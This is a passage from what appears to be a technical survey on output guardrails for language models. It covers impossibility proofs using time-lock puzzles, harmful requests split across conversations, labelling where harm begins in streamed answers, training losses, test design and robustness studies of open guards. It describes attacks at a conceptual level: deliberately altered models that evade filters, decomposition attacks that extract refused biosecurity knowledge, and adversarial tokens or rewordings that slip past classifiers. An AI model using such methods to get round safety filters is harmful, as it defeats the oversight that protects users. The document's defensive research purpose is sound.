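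The argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long sequence of calculations to solve, however many computers work on them at once. If such puzzles exist, one can construct a model that finds harmful instructions hidden in innocent-looking prompts, and no input filter can tell those prompts from ordinary ones while running much faster than the model. The model answers the hidden request in its normal way, so an output guardrail could still catch the answer, which is a reason to have one.

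Ball and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem about outputs. For any model, there is an altered version and a definition of harm such that the altered model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In the proof, the harm lies in a message locked behind a puzzle in the text, which only a hypothetical perfect judge can read. Solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer than running the model, so a user could not read the message either. The theorem therefore has little bearing on instructions that someone has to understand in order to misuse. It fits harms that emerge only when people act on an answer, such as their example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

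Ball and colleagues also concede that their models are contrived, but they cite the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that once looked artificial later led to real thefts. This history is a good reason not to claim that a guardrail is secure in every case. But the theorems show only that such models can exist, and do not estimate how often a guardrail would fail on a model that nobody built to defeat it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Their proofs neither establish nor rule out that such access would work.

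### Harm spread over several conversations

An exchange classifier examines only one conversation at a time. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can request harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. Every verdict may then be correct even though the assembled result is harmful. The danger is limited because the user has to know how the parts fit together. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet gives no real help, because the user must already know the text to put them in order.

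How much help the parts give is a matter of degree, and Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure it. Let p₀ be the probability that an attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker is still almost certainly wrong. In the experiments, one language model asked another harmless-looking questions, usually about six per attempt. Llama Guard 3, which checked both questions and answers, raised on average between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attempt.

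The paper then asks what it would take to guarantee that expected leakage stays below a limit ε. One method is to return the model's answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

and an empty reply otherwise, where L is the largest expected leakage that any single answer could cause. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, users receive 5 percent of the answers. If the same limit has to cover ten independent conversations, each gets a tenth of it, and users receive 0.5 percent. Harmless users lose the same share of the model's usefulness wherever the operator applies the method.

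The guarantee holds only if the operator can list the forbidden questions, describe what attackers already know and calculate L, which would be very hard in practice. An operator can instead restrict such measures to subjects close to the forbidden ones, or accept protection without a guarantee. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when harmless and harmful users want the same knowledge.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this risk on 50 biosecurity questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models tend to get wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly. When a weaker model split the questions into innocent-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, it answered 45.3 percent correctly, and a version trained for this task answered 50.6 percent correctly. Guessing among four options would score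 25 percent, so the real gain is smaller than the rise from 1.3 percent suggests, but it is still large enough to show that refusing direct questions is not enough to prevent misuse.

Brown and colleagues recommend defences that keep a record of each user's past requests and answers and act on the combined evidence. This can help, but it is difficult when each piece of evidence is weak. Suppose one user in 10,000 is pursuing a harmful project, and such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to have a conversation that looks suspicious. If the conversations are independent evidence, five suspicious ones raise the probability that a user is pursuing a harmful project from 0.01 percent to about 0.3 percent, and ten raise it to about 9 percent. Ten might justify a closer look at the account, but blocking it would be wrong about nine times in ten.

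The method in *Magnet* (2026) reduces each conversation to a checklist of capabilities that the assistant's answers demonstrated. If vⱼ is the list of zeros and ones for conversation j, the user's total is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

If one conversation demonstrates the first and third capabilities and another demonstrates the second and third, the combined record contains all three. Unrelated conversations in between don't remove any of them, just as harmless tokens don't lower a maximum. As with a maximum, the total can only grow, so a professional who uses the assistant every day may eventually demonstrate most of the capabilities on the list. Counting only recent conversations would reduce this problem, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

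Keeping a separate record for each account fails if the attacker changes accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this by grouping related conversations from different users. When a group becomes large or suspicious enough, a language model checks whether its conversations, taken together, belong to one campaign. The paper tests this method by hiding attacks among a much larger number of harmless coding conversations. A group can also contain unconnected users, such as students working on the same assignment. To form the groups, the operator has to store and compare the conversations of many users who have done nothing wrong.

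## Labelling and training for answers that turn harmful partway

A guard has to learn from labelled examples where in an answer the harm begins, because giving it the whole conversation doesn't teach it that. Labellers can mark the place consistently only if the policy settles the doubtful cases.

### Writing a policy that settles doubtful cases

Many published policies define a category of harm in one or two sentences, so labellers have to fill the gaps with their own judgement. Berlin and Swanda measured the effect by having GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, ranging from short published ones to a full constitution. For non-violent crime, two definitions led to different labels on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the pair. For hate speech, which has a narrower meaning, the range was 3 to 20.

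Each of their constitutions covers one category and lists what must be present for the label to apply, the steps for deciding, rulings on borderline cases, and worked examples. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. To write it, they merged a public description, a workbook for human labellers and a classification prompt, and ruled on points where these contradicted each other, such as whether criticising a public figure's work counts as harassment. Several models from different companies then label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system finds the ambiguous passage in the constitution and drafts a correction for a person to accept or reject.

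Language models applied these long documents more consistently than people did. On non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. On harassment, the figures were 43 for people and 38 for models, a difference of about two conversations in a set of 392. On ordinary chat logs, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the constitution cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Models can agree on a wrong reading, so people still need to check a sample of the labels.

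A constitution for a guardrail should describe permitted content as carefully as forbidden content. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which the developers reused for the output guardrail, has 29 policies on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate text and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire-science teaching. The developers generate harmless answers at several levels of detail so the guard can learn how much detail each policy permits, instead of treating the whole topic as unsafe.

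### Labelling the answer separately from the request

Berlin and Swanda label intent and content separately, which matters for training as well as for deciding what to block. Developers should train an output guardrail on the content label. If they copied the request's label onto the answer, every refusal of a harmful request would be labelled harmful in the training set.

Qwen makes a similar distinction in its policy. It uses the category "Jailbreak", an attempt to override a model's rules, only for prompts, and it labels answers by the harm they contain.

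Lenin and colleagues also label how the model handled each request. The table shows the three labels and how often each occurs in the 478,532 answers of their first training set.

| Label | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | The model answers the request | 73.3% |
| Refused | The model declines and provides nothing harmful | 19.7% |
| Mixed | The model partly refuses and partly complies | 7.0% |

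Only the "refused" label determines whether the answer is safe. Of the 384,077 answers that comply fully or partly, 144,721 are unsafe and the rest, more than 60 percent, are safe. If an answer declines and then gives a procedure, the refusal is still labelled safe but does not affect the label of the text after it.

A training set can have many answers labelled "mixed" but few that turn harmful partway. The set has 33,431 "mixed" answers, but only 3,122 of all its unsafe answers have any safe text before the harm begins. More than 90 percent of the "mixed" answers must therefore be either safe throughout or harmful from the first token.

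### What one label for the whole answer teaches

Suppose two training answers share the same harmless opening. Answer A then turns harmful and answer B stays harmless. If each answer has a single label that applies to all its tokens, the same opening is labelled harmful in A and harmless in B. For a score p on the opening, the average training loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the guard towards a score of 0.5 on text that contains no harm. More generally, the score that minimises the loss for an opening is the share of training answers starting with it that are harmful. The score then predicts whether the answer will turn harmful, when it should reflect only the text so far. According to Lenin and colleagues, the original Constitutional Classifiers were trained on labels of this kind.

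A forecast can let a guard stop an answer before the user sees anything harmful. But the first few words of an answer contain little information about how it will end, and the prompt contains more. A guard trained to forecast will therefore rely on the prompt, which helps explain why the base version of HaloGuard 2.0 judged only 13.9 percent of matched pairs correctly.

A developer can avoid the conflicting labels by training the guard only on its verdict after the last token, but the guard then isn't trained to judge unfinished text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on answers as they grew longer. It caught 98.4 percent of the harmful answers but also flagged 36.8 percent of the harmless ones. Another guard, trained from the same base model with labels on individual tokens, caught 97.2 percent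 of the harmful answers and flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones.

### Searching for the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream needs a label for every token, but most available training answers have only one label each. Qwen therefore uses a four-step search to find the first token at which each unsafe or controversial answer becomes unsafe.

1. Cut the answer off after a given token.
2. Have several language models continue the text from there, and have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge each completed answer. The token is a candidate if at least 85 percent of the completed answers are unsafe or controversial.
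3. Give the cut-off text to a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and ask whether it is unsafe as it stands, without predicting what comes next.
4. Take the earliest token that passes both checks as the onset. That token and all later ones get the answer's original label, and the earlier ones count as safe.

The larger model's check is necessary because the continuations are predictions of how the answer might go on. Most continuations of an opening such as "Sure, here is how" may turn harmful, even though the opening itself contains nothing harmful. Qwen chose the 85 percent threshold because it matched human labels well in pilot experiments.

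The search takes a lot of computation. With 20 continuations per token, a 300-token answer would need 6,000 continuations and as many verdicts, unless the developer tested only some positions. The labels can also be wrong because of errors by the guard that classifies the continuations. Once the cut-off text contains harm, every completed answer contains it too, so nearly all of them should count as unsafe. If the guard misses the harm in more than 15 percent of them, perhaps because a long harmless continuation follows, the search places the onset too late.

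Qwen tested the finished streaming guard by asking people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each answer, since annotators seldom agree on the exact token. The guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86 percent of 813 answers. This figure may overstate how precisely the guard locates harm in mixed answers, because Qwen had removed answers on which the annotators disagreed. Also, when the harm begins in the first sentence, even a guard that judged only the prompt could flag the right place.

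### Onset labels with extra weight near the change

Lenin and colleagues store the onset, the point where an answer turns harmful, as a character position and convert it to a token. Tokens before the onset are labelled 0, and the rest are labelled 1. In the first training set, a language model found the onset by quoting the earliest passage that made the answer unsafe, and software then located the quotation in the text. The developers left an answer out of the training loss if two such models disagreed about it, or if it was unsafe but the length limit had cut off its harmful passage.

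The loss is a weighted average of the errors at all labelled tokens. In an answer that changes from safe to unsafe, tokens within 16 positions of the onset of harm get five times the normal weight in the first round of training and three times in the second. In a 200-token answer with its onset at token 81, the 33 tokens with extra weight make up 16.5 percent of the answer but about 50 percent of its weight in the first round and 37 percent in the second. Since the extra weight applies on both sides of the onset, training penalises the guard more both for flagging just before the harm begins and for reacting late.

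Extra weight cannot make up for a lack of examples. If every answer in the first set were 200 tokens long, and the few that turn harmful partway did so at token 81, those few would have about 1 percent of the total weight even after the increase.

### A loss that concentrates on the harmful part

Cunningham and colleagues trained their activation probe without knowing the onset. They kept one label for the whole exchange and changed how much each token contributes to the loss:

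L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Tℓ_T

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (e^(z̄₁/τ) + … + e^(z̄_T/τ))

Here z̄ₜ is the average logit over the last 16 tokens, and ℓₜ is the usual classification error of the score σ(z̄ₜ) against the exchange's label. The sum starts at the first position with 16 tokens to average. The temperature τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. A very large τ would weight every position equally.

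Suppose answers A and B share a harmless opening of 100 tokens, followed by 20 harmful tokens in A and 20 harmless ones in B. The probe gives A's ending a logit of +3 and B's −3. The table compares two possible logits for the opening, leaving out the 16-token averaging for simplicity.

| Logit for the shared opening | Average loss with equal weights | Average loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
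| −3 (clearly harmless) | 1.30 | 0.07 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.59 | 0.43 |

With equal weights, the probe does better by giving the opening an intermediate score, whereas with softmax weights it does better by scoring the opening as harmless. Each harmful token in A then has about 400 times the weight of an opening token, so the wrong label on the opening has little effect. The softmax weights also penalise any confident false alarm in a harmless answer, which is useful for a streaming guard because a single flag can stop the answer.

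The formula rewards high scores anywhere in a harmful exchange, even where the text is harmless. If the prompt alone reveals which exchanges are harmful, the probe can give high scores from the first token and still have a low loss. The training data must include harmless answers to the same prompts so that scoring this way raises the loss. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so their results do not show that it learned where the harm begins.

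### Labels for words and sentences

With onset labels, every token after the onset is labelled unsafe, even if the answer returns to a harmless subject. Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset labels individual words instead. One of its answers sorts numbers, writes a poem about the ocean, explains how to break into an email account and ends with an omelette recipe. Only words in the part about the email account are labelled harmful.

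FineHarm contains about 29,000 answers. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words. Among the 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46.0 percent of the sentences and 32.8 percent of the words are labelled harmful. The sentence figure is the better estimate of how much of an answer is harmful, because the software does not mark words such as "the" and "with".

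Li and colleagues accept that parts of speech are only a rough guide to harm. They had tried two other labelling methods, but found the labels unreliable when they inspected them. The first method marked words to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave very different probabilities. The second asked GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting words.

Their guard, the streaming content monitor, learns from the word labels and from a label for the whole answer. Its loss is

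L = αL_token + (1 − α)L_answer + βL_logic,

where α and β set the balance between the parts. The third part compares the guard's score for the whole answer, a, with its highest token score, m:

L_logic = −log(1 − a + am).

If a is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, this part is 1.27. If m rises to 0.95, it falls to 0.05. This part therefore penalises the guard for calling an answer harmful without finding a harmful token in it. When the guard finds a harmful token but calls the answer harmless, the penalty is tiny, at 0.01 for an a of 0.1 and an m of 0.9. The token labels have to prevent that kind of false alarm.

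Adding the third part raised the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers from 92.5 to 97.9 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 96.1 to 97.5 in the 7-billion version. But about 40 percent of the harmful answers collected for FineHarm, and none of the harmless ones, came from an uncensored model. The test answers came from the same collection, so a guard could have scored well partly by recognising that model's style. The monitor also appears to use words such as "However" that often come just before the harm, so it may still be predicting harm before it appears to some extent.

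*SentGuard* (2026) labels text at the ends of sentences, a compromise between labelling every token and giving one label for the whole answer. Its training conversations are cut off at these points, and each cut-off text has a safety label. In use, the guard checks one sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Working by sentence requires far fewer checks than scoring every token, and people can label sentences more consistently than tokens.

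| Method | How it locates the harm | Treatment of a harmless opening | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label copied to every token | It doesn't | Labelled harmful | Scores become forecasts |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Sampled continuations and a judge | Labelled safe | Needs much computation and can inherit the labelling guard's errors |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | A judge's quotation, or an onset fixed when the answer is generated | Labelled safe, with extra weight near the onset | Needs many answers with late onsets |
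| Softmax-weighted loss | The probe's own scores during training | Labelled harmful, but with almost no weight | Can settle on the prompt |
| FineHarm | A sentence judge and parts of speech | Labelled safe | Word labels are only approximate |

### Corrective training with twins

The base version of HaloGuard 2.0 still judged the prompt despite accurate onset labels, because so few of its training answers changed partway. Lenin and colleagues therefore made a second training set of 106,043 answers, 52,761 safe and 53,282 unsafe, modelled on the base guard's mistakes. Each safe answer is paired with an unsafe one that responds to the same prompt in similar words.

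Twin answers share a prompt, topic and vocabulary, so a guard has to use the rest of the answer to tell them apart. The developers had earlier tried relabelling borderline answers as safe without such twins, and recall fell by 17 points, which shows why both twins are needed.

In the new set, 51.2 percent of the unsafe answers begin with safe text such as a caveat, a refusal or an overview. As a result, only about a quarter of the answers in the set are unsafe at the first token, compared with up to 54 percent of answers to prompts from the harmful pool in the first set. The developers generated the safe and harmful parts separately, so they know exactly where the harmful part begins. A separate judge checked the labels of every pair.

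The developers trained a copy of the base guard on the new set and averaged its weights with those of the original. They did the same for the multilingual version.

| | English, before | English, after | Multilingual, before | Multilingual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 | 64.9 | 83.1 |
| False positive rate | 23.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| False negative rate | 30.2% | 19.5% | 31.7% | 7.5% |

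In English, false positives fell by 38 percent, from 1,465 to 912. Lenin and colleagues attribute the gain in F1 mainly to this drop, but misses also fell by about 35 percent, judging by their error rates. The false positive rate fell from 14.1 to 5.4 percent on responses from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but only from 27.7 to 27.0 percent on Aegis 2.0. All these gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the new data targeted errors on the same benchmarks.

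The multilingual version's F1 rose even though its main training set doesn't mark where harm begins. Every unsafe answer in that set counts as unsafe from its first token. The higher F1 is therefore poor evidence that this version can find harm that starts late in non-English answers.

### The cost of averaging the two models

The released guard is the equal average of the two models, calculated separately for each weight:

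θ_released = ½θ_base + ½θ_corrective.

Neither simpler alternative worked as well as averaging. In an earlier round, the corrective model alone had an F1 of 69.1 and a model trained from scratch on both sets together had 70.7, both below the base guard's 72.8. According to Lenin and colleagues, the corrective model relied less on the prompt and on trigger words, but its scores fell within a narrower range, and no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before. Averaging restored the range and kept most of the correction.

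It also lost much of its ability to catch harm that begins partway through an answer. Lenin and colleagues measured this as onset recall, using the matched pairs. They had compared different averages in an earlier round.

| Model | Onset recall | Average F1 on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of base and corrective | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

Using the corrective model alone instead of the equal average gained 25 points of onset recall and lost 4.7 points of F1. An operator who expects many mixed answers may well prefer the corrective model alone, and Lenin and colleagues suggest giving it more weight when catching harm early matters most. The equal average would score higher on benchmark F1 because late harm is rare in most test sets.

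The exact size of the trade-off between onset recall and F1 is uncertain. The matched pairs came from the same generation process as the corrective answers, which probably inflates the corrective model's onset recall. Its F1 may be too low because all the models used the same stopping rule, and thresholds that suit the averaged model may be wrong for a model whose scores cover a narrower range. A fairer comparison would choose new thresholds for each model and measure onset recall on answers from another source.

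### A checklist for a training set with mixed answers

1. Write rulings for answers that refuse and then comply, add a warning, use a fictional frame or quote harmful material. Have models from different companies label a sample, and revise the policy where they disagree.

2. Store the intent of the request, the harm in the answer and the model's behaviour as separate labels. Train the output guardrail on the harm in the answer.

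3. Record the onset of every unsafe answer, together with the passage that makes it unsafe. Leave out answers whose onset is in dispute, and check that the length limit has not removed the harmful passage.

4. Count how many unsafe answers have safe text before the onset. Nobody has established the best share, so compare several.

5. Vary the harmless material. It should include refusals, warnings, overviews and replies to unrelated requests, and some of it should come after the harmful passage.

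6. Give each safe answer on a sensitive subject an unsafe twin with the same prompt, a similar length and the same generator. Adding safe answers alone can teach the guard that the whole subject is safe.

7. If the unsafe answers consist of two separately generated parts, build some safe answers in the same way. Otherwise the guard may learn to recognise the join.

8. Include very short harmful answers, and ordinary answers that contain alarming words in an innocent sense.

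9. Remove copies and near-copies of the test answers. Do not use errors on the final test set to design new training examples.

10. When averaging two models, try several proportions and choose new thresholds for each. Compare onset recall and false positives as well as F1 before deciding which model to release.

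## Testing a guardrail on mixed answers

A developer who has trained a guard on answers that turn harmful late still has to test whether it catches them. F1 on the standard benchmarks is a poor guide, because so few of their harmful answers begin with harmless text that mixed answers barely affect the score.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers, and 22 of the harmful ones turn harmful partway through, the same share as in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set. A guard that catches 85 percent of the harmful answers and flags 10 percent of the harmless ones has an F1 of 0.87. If it missed all 22 but still caught 85 percent of the other harmful answers, its F1 would fall only to 0.86. F1 can also be higher for the guard that is worse at catching late harm, as it was when Lenin and colleagues compared their averaged guard with the corrective model alone.

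### Building the test cases

The harmful passages should come from material the organisation has already cleared for testing, such as answers in published benchmarks, so that nobody has to write new ones. Two people mark where each passage begins and ends. The developer then places each passage in harmless text and varies the passage's length, position and share of the answer.

The share is the length of the passage divided by the length of the answer. The table gives the answer length for two passage lengths and three shares.

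| Harmful passage | 50% of the answer | 20% of the answer | 5% of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

Along a row, the harmful share falls as the answer gets longer, so either change could cause a rise in misses. To separate the two, the developer can compare a 20-token harmful passage in a 400-token answer with a 100-token one in a 500-token answer. The answers are similar in length, but the harmful share is four times as large in the second.

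The passage can go at the start, in the middle or at the end of the answer, so the six combinations become 18 kinds of mixed answer. Each passage should also be tested alone, as a baseline. Because every condition uses the same passages, a difference between two conditions cannot come from one set being easier to recognise.

Every mixed answer also needs a harmless counterpart with the same prompt and surrounding text, but with a harmless passage of similar length on the same subject in place of the harmful one. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of chat models, similarly pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless prompt to reveal unnecessary refusals.

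Both twins also have the same joins between pieces of text, so a guard that reacts to the joins should flag both. The test should still include some naturally written mixed answers, because a result that holds only for assembled text would be of little use. The test cases should come from a different source than the training answers, unlike the matched pairs for HaloGuard 2.0.

### Fixing the false positive rate before counting misses

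Miss rates are comparable only between guards with the same false positive rate, because a guard that flagged every answer would miss no harmful ones. The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless answers the developer uses to measure it. With a single stopping rule, HaloGuard 2.0 flagged none of the harmless answers in HarmBench, 17.7 percent of those in SafeRLHF and 27.0 percent of those in Aegis 2.0. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark would have raised the average F1 by about three points. They did not do this, because a deployed guard has no information about which benchmark a request resembles.

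Cunningham and colleagues set their refusal rate at 0.1 percent on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Measuring such a low rate precisely takes many conversations. At 0.1 percent, 10,000 harmless conversations produce about 10 flags, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. With 100,000 conversations and 100 flags, the interval narrows to between 0.08 and 0.12 percent.

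The threshold then stays fixed throughout the test. The harmless twins give a second false positive rate, which will usually be higher because they are about sensitive subjects. A developer should report both rates.

### Measuring misses and delay

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate by share and position | Harmful answers not flagged, separately for each kind of mixed answer | Where detection fails |
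| Loss from mixing | Passages flagged alone but missed in a mixed answer, minus the reverse | The effect of the harmless text |
| False alarms on twins | Harmless twins flagged | Reliance on the prompt, the subject or the join |
| Early flags | Harmful answers flagged before the onset | Flags that the harmful passage did not cause |
| Harmful tokens passed | Tokens between the onset and the first flag, or the whole passage if there is no flag | How much the user could read |

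A single overall miss rate depends on how many cases of each kind the test contains. Suppose a guard misses 5 percent of harmful passages that make up half of the answer and 60 percent of those that make up a twentieth. Its overall miss rate would be 32.5 percent if the test had equal numbers of the two, and 10.5 percent if nine in ten cases were of the first kind.

For a streaming guard, let o be the position of the first harmful token and t the position at which the guard first flags the answer. If t is at least o, the number of harmful tokens that passed before the flag is

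d = t − o.

If the application holds back the last k tokens, the user sees only d − k harmful tokens, or none if k is larger than d. If t is smaller than o, no harmful tokens passed, and the answer counts as an early flag.

Averaging the delay only over the answers a guard catches makes a guard that misses many answers look fast. Suppose all the harmful passages are 100 tokens long. Guard A catches 90 percent of them after 30 harmful tokens, and guard B catches 60 percent after 5. If each miss counts as 100 tokens, guard A lets through an average of 37 harmful tokens per answer (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100) and guard B lets through 43 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100), so guard B exposes the user to more harmful text even though it reacts much faster.

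Many published results ignore the delay before a flag. In their probe comparison, Cunningham and colleagues accepted a flag at any point in an answer. They note that this may underestimate how many attacks succeeded, since the useful part of the answer could come before the flag.

### How many cases the test needs

If a guard catches all of its n test cases, its true miss rate may still be above zero. With a true miss rate p and independent cases, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

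p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Cases without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A guard that catches all 300 harmful answers in a test could therefore still miss up to one in a hundred. This limit applies to each kind of mixed answer separately, so a test with 18 kinds and 300 cases of each needs 5,400 harmful answers and the same number of twins. A smaller team could test fewer kinds, with enough cases of each.

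The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If a developer makes 300 answers by placing each of 30 passages in ten different surroundings, a passage that the guard detects in one answer will probably be easy to detect in the others. The 300 answers may then provide little more information than 30 independent cases. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results, should draw all ten answers that share a passage together.

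Comparing the same passages in two conditions requires fewer cases than comparing separate samples. McNemar's test uses only the passages whose verdict changes. If b passages are caught alone but missed in a mixed answer, and c are the reverse, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

With 300 passages, b = 40 and c = 10, the statistic is 900/50 = 18. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so the harmless text almost certainly made a difference. Across 18 such comparisons, however, chance would produce about one false finding at that level, so a cautious developer would require a probability below 0.05/18, or about 0.3 percent, for each.

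### Wrong labels and lenient graders

Of the 3,107 apparent errors that Lenin and colleagues reviewed, 19.4 percent involved a wrong label in the benchmark and 18.1 percent involved a disagreement over policy. Some errors had two causes and count towards both shares.

Anyone using the benchmark should correct labels that are wrong under its own rules. In a policy disagreement, the label may be right for the benchmark's makers but wrong for the operator, who then has to relabel the answer under their own policy.

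Correcting benchmark labels only where the guard disagrees with them makes the guard look more accurate than it is. Suppose a guard disagrees with the benchmark on 100 of 1,000 answers, and 19 of those labels are wrong. After correction, 81 errors remain. But if 2 percent of the other 900 labels are also wrong, the guard is wrong on those 18 answers too, and the true number of errors is 99. A reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the guard and the benchmark agree.

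Wrong labels also limit how low a miss rate the test can establish. If 2 percent of 300 passages labeled harmful are harmless, a perfect guard will appear to miss six passages. Establishing a miss rate near 1 percent therefore requires a smaller share of wrong labels.

Language models often label the test set, and they can have the same weakness as the guard. Anthropic published a paper on gaps in safety evaluations on 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions that an AI judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if the answer also contains harmful information. If that happens in this test, a mixed answer that the guard misses is counted as correctly passed, and the results don't show the failure. Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.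 For this test, the check should use mixed answers in particular, since a grader can match human labels on ordinary answers and still pass a harmful one because it has a disclaimer.

The paper also distinguishes tests that observe how a system behaves, such as benchmarks, from tests of whether a particular change caused a difference. Comparing a guardrail's results on a passage alone and on the same passage within harmless text can show whether the harmless text caused a difference, provided nothing else changes.

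### Robustness studies of open guards

Several groups have tested openly available guards built by others, and all found large weaknesses. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guards on altered inputs, including misspelled and disguised wording, and on attacks that exploit how language models follow instructions. Simple alterations got past most of the guards. Adding a single token chosen to mislead the classifier worked 44.5 percent of the time on average.

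Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3 percent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the published prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young concludes that every guard did substantially worse on new prompts and suggests that some may have seen the published ones in training.

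The accuracy figures exaggerate this difference because harmless prompts make up about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will be right on nearly all the harmless prompts, so its accuracy will be lower on the new set, which has a smaller share of them, even if it recognises harm equally well in both. The last two columns of the table give recall on harmful prompts alone, estimated from Young's published percentages. Recall on the new prompts is given as a range because the guards' results on the 10 harmless ones are unknown.

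| Guard | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, published prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard got much worse. Llama Guard 3 performed about equally badly on both sets, so its apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

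The guards may have seen the published prompts in training, but that is only one possible explanation for the remaining drops. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, and some may reflect a stricter policy than the guards were trained to apply. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want to allow.

The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard wrote an ordinary reply instead of a verdict in 13.6 percent of cases, and one version of Granite Guardian did so in 11.1 percent. Any test of a guard should count these replies separately from misses, because the application has to decide what to do when it gets no verdict. Changing the template around the prompt moved Qwen3Guard's accuracy by 1.0 point and the smaller ShieldGemma's by 20.7 points, so comparisons should use each guard's official template and name it.

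*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these studies. Its benchmark, also known as GuardSet-X, has more than 100,000 examples. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including law, finance and education. Language models without safety training wrote examples that break a rule, and a rewriting step produced harmless counterparts on the same topic.

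Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards and found that none was best in every field. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9 percent of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only 3.8 percent of those based on the European Union's AI Act. The smaller Granite Guardian caught 90.0 and 79.3 percent. Such differences partly reflect which harms each developer meant its guard to catch, so the figures measure how well a guard's policy fits a field as much as how well the guard recognises harm. The researchers also found that most guards were vulnerable to added text designed to mislead the classifier, though less so for the most severe harms.

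None of these three studies was designed to test mixed answers. They altered prompts, statements or conversations, and did not vary how much of an answer was harmful or where the harm began. Results on prompts may not carry over to answers. On WildGuardTest, the input guard HaloGuard 1.0 has an F1 of 95.9 on prompts, while HaloGuard 2.0, which is the same size, has 71.9 on answers. These are different guards judged by different labels, but with a gap this large, we can't assume that a guard that does well on prompts will also do well on answers. The nearest tests each cover one part of the problem. Feng and colleagues put a refusal before a harmful answer, *LongGuard* varied length and position, and Lenin and colleagues used matched pairs in which the harm starts late.

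### Human red-teaming as a measurement

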